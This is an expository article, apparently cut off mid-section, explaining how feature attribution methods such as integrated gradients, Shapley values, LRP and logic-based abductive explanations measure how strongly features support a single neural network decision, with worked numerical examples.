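# How strongly features support a single decision of a neural network

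## What it means for a feature to support one decision

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one answer from a fixed list. Feature attribution methods explain a single answer by giving each feature a signed number, its attribution score, which measures how strongly the feature counted for or against that answer. A doctor can use these scores to see which parts of an X-ray led to a diagnosis and compare them with their own reading, and a developer can use them to trace a mistake. Combining the scores gives a support value, a single number for how well supported the whole decision is.

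Explaining single predictions by feature contributions predates deep learning. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko described a method that compares a classifier's output for a case with its output when one feature's value is unknown.

Language models are also classifiers, because predicting the next word is classification with one class for every word in the vocabulary (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*). Asking why a model wrote "Paris" is therefore the same kind of question as asking why another model labelled a picture "dog".

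### From features to a probability

A feature is anything whose support someone measures: an input value, a word, a region of an image, or a pattern that the network detects internally. Networks compute in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and it says how strongly an internal feature is present for a given input. A fur detector might have an activation of 2.0 on a picture of a spaniel and 0 on a picture of a teapot. (Real units are seldom this tidy.)

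The last layer turns activations into one raw score per class, the logit. If $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $w_{k,i}$ its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ the bias for that class, the logit is

$$z_k = \sum_i a_i w_{k,i} + b_k .$$

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the logits are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. The class with logit 3.2 gets a probability of 0.74, and the runner-up, with logit 1.2, gets about 0.10.

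Only differences between logits matter to the softmax. Adding 10 to every logit changes no probability at all. With two classes the function reduces to

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{cat}})}} ,$$

and the difference $z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{cat}}$ equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "dog" divided by the probability of "cat". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 1.8 mean odds of about six to one.

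The log-odds scale is convenient because contributions add up on it but not on the probability scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it moves 0.95 only to 0.98. Scores computed on the two scales are not comparable, and researchers differ on which scale to use. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the logit as the quantity to explain in multiclass problems, whereas *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) uses the probability of the predicted class.

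A decision also needs a threshold. The usual rule for a yes-or-no question is to answer yes when the probability exceeds 0.5, which is the same as log-odds above 0. Someone who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold to 0.9, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer of a network scores "dog" against "cat" and has no bias term. Four internal features are active on one picture. The weight in each row is the feature's weight for "dog" minus its weight for "cat". The attribution score is the feature's activation times this weight.

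| Feature | Activation | Weight (dog minus cat) | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Ears | 1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Collar | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Whiskers | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Support is the sum of the positive scores, 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.0. Opposition is the sum of the sizes of the negative scores, 1.2. The net score is support minus opposition, 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. Since there is no bias, this is also the log-odds of "dog". The probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or 0.858, and the network outputs "dog".

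Suppose a second picture has fur at +1.1, ears at +0.7 and nothing else. Support is 1.8, opposition is zero, and the probability of "dog" is again 0.858. The whiskers cancelled two fifths of the support on the first picture, while none was cancelled on the second, but nobody could tell this from the output probability.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, prove the general version. For any nonzero net score $n$ and any total $m$ at least as large as $|n|$, support of $(m+n)/2$ and opposition of $(m-n)/2$ produce exactly that net score and total. In a two-class problem, a network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer, depends only on the net score, so it does not determine the total. Opoku and Banahene add that this is a fact about arithmetic and does not imply that a decision with heavy opposition is more likely to be wrong.

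The cancellation can be very large. In a film review that Jurafsky and Martin work through, three positive words contribute +7.5, three first- or second-person pronouns +1.5, and a length term of 4.19 contributes +2.9, while two negative words contribute −10 and one "no" −1.2. Support totals 11.9 and opposition 11.2. Adding a bias of 0.1 gives a net score of 0.83 and a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. A review with only one weakly positive feature could get the same probability.

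Support and opposition both depend on how finely the features are divided. Combining the ears and whiskers in the first dog picture into a single feature, "head", gives it a score of 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. Support falls to 2.1 and opposition to 0.3, but the net score is still 1.8 because regrouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the sum. A figure for the amount of opposition to a decision is therefore meaningful only with a list of the features counted.

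How much a feature supports a class also depends on which alternative the class is compared with. In a three-way version of the review task, Jurafsky and Martin give the exclamation mark a weight of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. An exclamation mark supports "positive" over "neutral" by 8.8, but over "negative" by only 0.4. To account for this, Opoku and Banahene compute support and opposition separately for the predicted class against each of its rivals.

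### Support in one case and importance on average

Many tools report how important a feature is over a whole dataset. This helps reveal whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray, but it does not show how much the feature supported a particular decision. In the two-class film example, the exclamation mark has a weight of +2.0, close to that of a positive word, and may well matter across thousands of reviews, but it contributed nothing to the decision on the review above, which did not contain one. Averages can also mislead about direction. If a feature adds 2 to the score in half of all cases and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average contribution is zero even though it changes the score in every case.

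Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured what is lost by averaging attribution scores over sentences. They ran GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on film-review sentences and expressed its activations as features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations with a few features from a large dictionary. They trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from those features and computed attribution scores for the classifiers' outputs, both for each sentence and averaged over sentences. Then they set features to zero one at a time and recorded the change in the language model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

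Over 100 sentences, counting only features active in the sentence, the single-sentence scores had a weak positive rank correlation with the signed effects, 0.14 for a linear classifier and 0.09 for a small neural network. The averaged scores had negative correlations, −0.31 and −0.44, so averaging lost the direction in which a feature pushed. But the averaged scores predicted the size of the effect about as well as the single-sentence scores for the linear classifier, and clearly better for the neural network. The single-sentence scores' correlations with the signed effects are also too low to make them a good guide to what the language model does. This may be partly because the scores explained the small classifiers, while the test measured the language model.

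### Why the sums are exact in the last layer and ambiguous below it

*Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a network with one hidden layer as logistic regression on features that the network has learned. This is why each attribution score in the dog-and-cat example is a separate term in a sum. Setting the collar's activation to zero while holding the other three fixed lowers the net score by exactly 0.5, whatever the values of the other three.

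Ears and whiskers are themselves the products of earlier layers, though, and a user may want to know which pixels were responsible. There the terms no longer come apart. The textbook's smallest example is a network for "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden units,

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

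and its output is $h_1-2h_2$. When both inputs are 1, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the last layer adds +2 and −2 to get 0. At the level of the hidden units everything is clear: support 2, opposition 2. But how much did $x_1$ contribute? Switching $x_1$ on while $x_2$ is off raises the output from 0 to 1. Switching it on while $x_2$ is on lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both statements are true of the network, and no single number for $x_1$ can record them both. The two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

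*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) starts from four ways a feature can interact with the rest of the input: the feature alone is enough for the prediction, the rest of the input is enough without it, either is enough on its own, or both are needed. Testing features by removing them one at a time gives misleading results in the last two cases. Two features both appear useless when either is enough, because removing just one changes nothing, and each appears fully responsible when both are needed, because removing either one loses the prediction.

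Deep networks pose a further obstacle because their outputs flatten out. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image classifier that gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. In a linear model, if you multiply each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, the products add up to the whole score apart from the bias. For the fireboat image, they added up to only 0.000046, because small changes to the image's pixels barely changed the output.

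### Baseline and completeness

Measuring what a feature contributed means comparing the actual case with one in which the feature is absent. The input, or distribution of inputs, that represents this absence is called the baseline. It might be a black image, a row of zeros or an average over the training data, and researchers disagree about which to use. In the dog-and-cat example, the baseline was all four activations at zero. If it had been an average picture with a fur activation of 1.5, fur would have scored 0.8 × (2.0 − 1.5) = 0.4 instead of 1.6. So even in a linear layer, the sums are exact only once the baseline is fixed.

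Completeness is the property that the attribution scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Writing $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x') .$$

In the example, 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.8 − 0. Completeness rules out the fireboat failure because every part of the output must be accounted for, but it does not determine how to divide the total among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function that multiplies two inputs, evaluated where both inputs are 1 and the output is therefore 1. If both inputs are zero in the baseline, two standard methods give each input a half. If the baseline instead has the first input at 1 and the second at zero, the second input gets the whole output and the first gets nothing. Both divisions are complete, but they explain the output relative to different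 baselines.

The score at the baseline may also differ from the decision threshold. In the dog-and-cat layer, both happen to be zero. With a bias of −1 towards "cat", the four scores would still sum to 1.8, but the log-odds would be 0.8 and the probability 0.69. Opoku and Banahene count this offset as another item for or against the answer, so the total measures the distance to the threshold.

### Five answers to what support means

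People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about what a feature's support is. Some define it as the share of the output score that a fair division would credit to the feature. Others define it as a guarantee, where a set of features supports an answer if fixing them keeps the answer the same whatever values the other features take. Those who treat support as evidence ask how far a feature should raise or lower belief in the answer, and some keep the evidence for and against separate, as in Dempster-Shafer theory, a calculus for degrees of belief. Support can also mean similarity to past cases, so that a decision is well supported when its features resemble those usual for the class or those of stored examples. Finally, support can be defined as how much the output changes when someone removes or alters the feature inside the working network.

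## Support as a share of the output score

In the dog-and-cat example, the four attribution scores add up to exactly 1.8, the log-odds of "dog". People who define a feature's support as the part of the output score it accounts for require that the parts add up to the full score in a whole network too.

The gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each feature, is an alternative measure, but it shows how sensitive the output is to each feature, not how much each feature contributed. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that doubles each of two inputs and adds the results. For the input (3, −1) the output is 6 − 2 = 4, and for (−1, 3) it is −2 + 6 = 4. Both slopes are 2 in both cases, even though the positive contribution comes from the first feature in one case and the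 second in the other. The shares do differ between the two cases, being 6 and −2 for the first input and −2 and 6 for the second.

Adding the shares of any group of features also gives a total in the units of the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the score, and all other pairs for −3%. They consider completeness especially desirable when people use the score as a number, such as an insurance premium estimated from someone's credit record.

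Economists had already studied a version of this problem, in which several parties must divide the cost of a joint project and the cost depends on all their demands together. They wrote down conditions that a reasonable division should meet and proved that few divisions meet them all. Sundararajan and colleagues applied these results to neural networks because they distrusted experiments. No test they could think of separated the faults of the attribution method from the faults of the network and the side effects of disturbing the data. A proof about the method can at least rule out the method's own faults. If only one way of dividing the score meets a few conditions that nearly everyone accepts, the measure of a feature's support no longer depends on personal preference.

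### Gradient times input

The simplest way to extend the linear calculation to a deep network is to multiply each input by the slope of the output at that input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) .$$

In a linear layer the slopes are the weights, so this gives the scores in the dog-and-cat table. In any other network it estimates how far the output would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it therefore has a built-in baseline of zero.

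Shrikumar and colleagues use a very small network to show what goes wrong. It has two inputs and computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2) .$$

The output is 0 when both features are absent and 1 when one or both are present. At the input (1, 1), the expression inside the maximum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the maximum is 0 and stays at 0 under any small change to either feature. Both slopes are therefore zero, and each feature's score is 1 × 0 = 0. The scores account for none of the output's increase from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1.

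The output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the two features grows from 0 to 1, then saturates at 1. The slope at (1, 1) is zero because it measures only the flat part of the function. Removing either feature alone also leaves the output unchanged, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1.

The fireboat classifier described earlier, whose gradient scores added up to almost nothing, is a larger, real network that behaves the same way. According to Unofficial Google Data Science, its score rose steeply while the picture was still very dark and flattened once the brightness passed about a fifth of its final level. At full brightness, the gradients highlighted pixels below a bridge, although those pixels had no visible connection with the boat.

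Slopes can also change abruptly. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0 for inputs up to 10 and then rises. At an input of 9.9, gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the feature's score is 10.1 and the bias's score is −10.

### Integrated gradients

Since the slope at the end of the journey can be misleading, Sundararajan and colleagues average it over the whole journey. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

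$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is how far that feature moved.

In the saturated example, both features equal $\alpha$ along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − 2$\alpha$). The slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1 up to the halfway point and 0 after it. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and $x_1$ changes by 1, so its score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for $x_2$, so the scores add up to the output of 1.

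The scores always add up to the total change in the output. At each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of every feature's slope times its movement. Adding up the steps gives the total change, which is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. A user can check the sum and add more points if it is off.

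The method has helped people find faults in networks. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the name "charles" supported the answer type "yes or no". In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

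### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a total in 1951, for players who earn a payoff by cooperating. Applied to a network, the players are the features and the payoff $v(S)$ is the output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that feature joins, over every order in which the $n$ features could join:

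$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

In the saturated example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be added in two orders. In either order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature's average contribution is 0.5.

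Each feature alone has a value of 1, but the two together also have a value of 1 instead of 2, so their joint effect is −1. The Shapley value splits every joint effect equally among the features involved, which gives each feature here a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both scores include the interaction, but readers can't see it from the scores alone.

Four axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely. The values add up to the total payoff. Features that make the same difference to every set get the same value. A feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero. If the payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

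The difficulty is that the computation grows rapidly with the number of features. With 4 features there are 16 subsets and 24 orders, and with 20 features there are more than a million subsets. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orders. Even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network. Sampling a few orders at random reduces the computation, but many of the inputs are still mixtures of image and baseline unlike anything in the training data.

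SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made Shapley values popular for explaining predictions. It typically uses the training data as its baseline. Completeness then means the scores add up to the output minus its average over those data. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, estimates the values from a sample of subsets of features.

### What the axioms settle

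Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy nearly the same conditions. Both are complete and linear, and both give a score of zero to any feature that the function ignores. Both also satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks get the same scores if they produce the same output for every input.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a result from Eric Friedman's work on cost sharing, which shows that only path methods and averages of path methods meet these four conditions. A path method adds up slopes along some route from the baseline to the input. They then prove that the straight line is the only single route that treats symmetrical features alike. On any other route, one feature is ahead of another at some point. They construct a function that is symmetrical in those two features, behaves like their product during that stretch, and stays constant along the rest of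 the route. The feature that moves later gets more credit because its partner is already large, so two features with identical roles get different scores.

Symmetrical features also get equal Shapley values because the method averages over many routes, one for each order in which the features can be added. The table compares the methods on four small functions, with all features at zero in the baseline. The "exclusive or" network is the one from the previous section.

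| Function and input | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| "Exclusive or" network at (1, 1) | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (2, 3, 4) | 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Smaller of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The last row comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$, so a slight change to $x_2$ never affects the output and $x_1$ gets all the credit. If whole features are switched on one after the other, the output stays at 0 until both are on, so they share the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". This is a gap in the case for shares, because the axioms exclude many divisions but allow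 both of these very different ones, and don't determine which is the feature's support.

The "exclusive or" row is a more serious problem for reading the scores as support. Both features score 0, the same as a feature that has no effect on the output, because each one's positive and negative effects cancel when averaged. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses to combine them.

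The axioms also apply only once a baseline and an output scale have been chosen. The original paper on integrated gradients divides a probability among the features, while most work on language models divides a logit. A feature's share also doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting this. Critics who define support as a guarantee have built small classifiers on which SHAP ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones.

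### Passing the score back through the layers

Integrated gradients and Shapley values treat the network as a single function. Other methods start from the output score and pass it back one layer at a time, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs. The calculation at each unit is simple even when the network is complex.

Landecker and colleagues called their version contribution propagation. At the top is a linear classifier, where each feature's contribution is its value times its weight. Below that, a unit's contribution is the sum of what it gets from the units it feeds:

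$$C(X_i) = \sum_j C(X_i \mid X_j)\, C(X_j) .$$

$C(X_i \mid X_j)$ is the fraction of unit $j$'s value that is due to unit $i$. The fractions for each unit $j$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A unit that takes the maximum of its inputs passes all of its contribution to the largest one, or divides it equally if there is a tie. A unit that measures how closely its inputs match a stored pattern gives more to the inputs that match well. Since no fraction is negative, an input that lowered the value of a unit favouring "chair" can get a small share of the credit for "chair" but can never be counted against it.

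One test of the method used a network that classified images as chairs or dalmatians with 94% accuracy. In 5 of the 60 test images, the network was judged to have given the right answer mainly because of the background. Another test used a picture edited to contain both a chair and a dalmatian. The network classified it as "dalmatian", and the contributions showed some support for "chair" on one side of the picture and stronger support for "dalmatian" on the dog.

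Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, allows negative shares at every layer. Its basic rule, the epsilon rule, divides the relevance $R_j$ of a unit in proportion to what each input added to the unit's total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j , \qquad z_j = \sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j .$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as $z_j$ and prevents division by zero. A nonlinear function with one input and one output, such as the ReLU, passes its relevance on unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting conservation principle: in each layer, the relevance of all the units adds up to the logit.

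In the saturated example, the output of 1 consists of a constant 1 minus a hidden unit whose activation is 0. LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant and 0 to the hidden unit, so both features also get 0. Contribution propagation gives the features 0 for the same reason. Gradient times input gives them 0 too, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP in its original form reduces to gradient times input whenever all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is. LRP can still count as conserving the score, even though the features get none of it, because Bach and colleagues treat every bias as an extra hidden unit with its own share.

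Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this with DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from the baseline. For a nonlinear unit, the "Rescale" rule replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, the expression inside the maximum goes from 1 at the baseline to −1, a change of −2. The maximum goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ratio is 0.5. Each feature rises by 1, which lowers the expression by 1 and so contributes −0.5 to the change in the maximum. The output subtracts the maximum, so each feature scores +0.5.

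DeepLIFT takes one backward pass, and *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) treats it as an efficient approximation to SHAP. The approximation can be poor. When a network is wired in a common way to output the smaller of two inputs, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, whereas Shapley values would split it between the two. Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately and comes closer to the Shapley values.

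Layer-by-layer methods break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always agree:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) .$$

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, and 2 and −1 for the second. Each pair adds up to 1, but the opposing score is twice as large for the second network. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

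How serious this is depends on what someone wants to know. Training can end at either arrangement by chance, and a doctor asking which part of an X-ray counted towards a diagnosis doesn't care which one it was. But anyone scoring internal features has chosen to study the network's internal structure, and two networks with different internal features need not have the same scores.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

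Current language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a step called attention to move information between them. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of "value" vectors $V$ from the tokens it can draw on. The weights $A$ are themselves products of the network, calculated from "query" and "key" vectors:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV ,$$

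where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The epsilon rule has no answer to the product $AV$, where both factors depend on the input.

An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half the relevance of each product to each factor. This is the Shapley division of a product with a baseline of zero. For the softmax, with inputs $z_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R_i$, they pass back

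$$z_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big) .$$

These amounts may not add up to the relevance that came in, and the rest goes to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax should have such a term because it outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, need another rule. A linear approximation of these layers would leave almost all the relevance in the bias, so Achtibat and colleagues treat the rescaling factor as a constant.

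The methods were compared by replacing tokens or image regions with a neutral value, starting with those rated most relevant in one run and least relevant in another. With a good method, the network's score should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two score curves, where higher is better. ViT-B-16 is an image classifier, and LLaMA 2 7B is a language model from Meta.

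| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Integrated gradients has much better axioms than AttnLRP but did much worse, so completeness and invariance evidently do not guarantee that a method will find the tokens whose removal matters most. On images, though, most of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from a noise-reducing variant of the linear rule. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same variant.

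Which method ranks higher also depends on the test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with the effect of removing one token at a time from the input to BERT, an older language model. CP-LRP matched those effects better. Treating the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule for products could work better in the earlier ones.

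You et al. also prove that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the factor 4 gets half of the 24 and the other two get 6 each, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of scores add up to 24. Setting any one factor to zero changes the output by 24 in either order of multiplication.

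Part of the score can also go missing when a method leaves out a feature. Many transformers encode the order of the tokens by adding a position vector to each token's own vector at the input. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that earlier methods violate conservation in such models because they ignore the position vector's share. Their method uses the epsilon rule to divide each token's relevance between its own vector and its position vector, and they report better results than AttnLRP on text and images. However, their final token scores keep only positive contributions, so they no longer record opposition or add up to the output.

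### Use and cost in 2025 and 2026

For large language models, the number of times a method must run the network determines whether it is practical. Removing tokens one by one takes one run per token, and Achtibat and colleagues did not apply KernelSHAP to their language models because it would have required too much computation. SHAP is still used on smaller models, such as the sentiment classifiers that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained.

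LRP became cheap when researchers rewrote it as gradient times input with an altered gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which scores past measurements by their influence on a forecast, uses the form

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f(x) ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient with special rules at the nonlinear steps. Ordinary training software can compute it in one backward pass. To save memory, the software can store only some of the activations and recompute the others when it needs them. LRP then takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, offers this for language and image models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends LRP to other architectures by working on the record of operations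 that such software already keeps.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a related method, RelP, to the internal units of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They replace each nonlinear function with a constant multiplier equal to the ratio of its output to its input, then score each unit by multiplying its activation by the slope of the target with respect to that activation. (In the saturated example, the ReLU's multiplier would be 0, so both features would still score 0.) The target is the sum of the five highest logits, so the scores measure support for the five most likely next words together. They calculate each unit's contribution to the individual words separately.

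Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use AttnLRP to explain single wrong choices. They take the first token at which a model goes wrong, find an alternative that would have corrected the error, and divide the difference between the two logits among the input tokens. In one case they told Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, not to use commas, but it wrote one where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative in this model, though it was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B.

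On one of their benchmarks, the prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. They also wanted to trace relevance between layers in an attribution graph, which would ordinarily take a separate backward pass for every internal state. They made this more efficient by packing many passes into one batch, dropping states with very low relevance, and starting with one total for each token in each layer.

Finding a suitable alternative token was harder, and the researchers managed it for just under 200 of 926 failures. On three of the four benchmarks, covering instruction following, coding and tasks with digital tools, they judged that the scores of the input tokens were enough to show what had gone wrong in most of these cases. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens usually stopped the model from making the error. They could not explain many of the mathematical failures. For example, when Qwen3-0.6B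 preferred a wrong digit after computing a power of 1.0175, the scores did not show where the calculation had failed.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's token scores to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text. It uses the scores while the model is answering.

In practice, these users do not require the shares to add up exactly to the output score. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP for its results on tests of faithfulness, knowing that it does not strictly conserve relevance. They also exclude special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, when they scale their scores, because those tokens often receive a disproportionate share. Arora and colleagues also ignore the start marker.

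## Support as a guarantee that the answer stays the same

A feature can receive a large share of the output score even if the answer would have been the same without it. Researchers in logic-based explanation, including João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, therefore start from the answer instead of the score. They look for features that guarantee the answer whatever values the other features take.

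Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three inputs each range from 0 to 4, and two hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 - x_3) .$$

The network outputs class 1 if $h_1 - 4h_2$ is zero or more, and class 2 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 3), the hidden activations are $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the output is class 1.

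Suppose $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_3$ at 3 while $x_2$ varies. Then $h_2$ is ReLU($x_2$ − 4), which is 0 for every allowed value of $x_2$, so the answer cannot change. Fixing only one of $x_1$ and $x_3$ is not enough. If only $x_1$ is fixed, $x_2 = 4$ and $x_3 = 0$ would give 2 − 12 = −10. If only $x_3$ is fixed, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$ would give 3 − 4 = −1.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

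An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the answer and has no redundant members. If $v$ is the actual input and $\kappa(x)$ the class the network gives to an input $x$, the guarantee for a set $S$ is

$$\text{for every } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v) .$$

For $S$ to be an abductive explanation, no proper subset of $S$ can have the same property. In the small network, $x_1$ and $x_3$ form an abductive explanation, and so do the other two pairs of inputs, so this decision has three abductive explanations.

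A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the answer when they vary and all the others stay fixed, again with no redundant members. In the small network, every pair of inputs is a contrastive explanation, because varying both can change the answer and varying only one cannot.

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If a pair shared none, you could change the answer by varying the features in the contrastive explanation while keeping those in the abductive explanation fixed, but fixing those features guarantees that the answer stays the same. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a full list of either kind determines the other.

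A published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, analysed, shows how this works with more features. One patient's answer had four abductive explanations:

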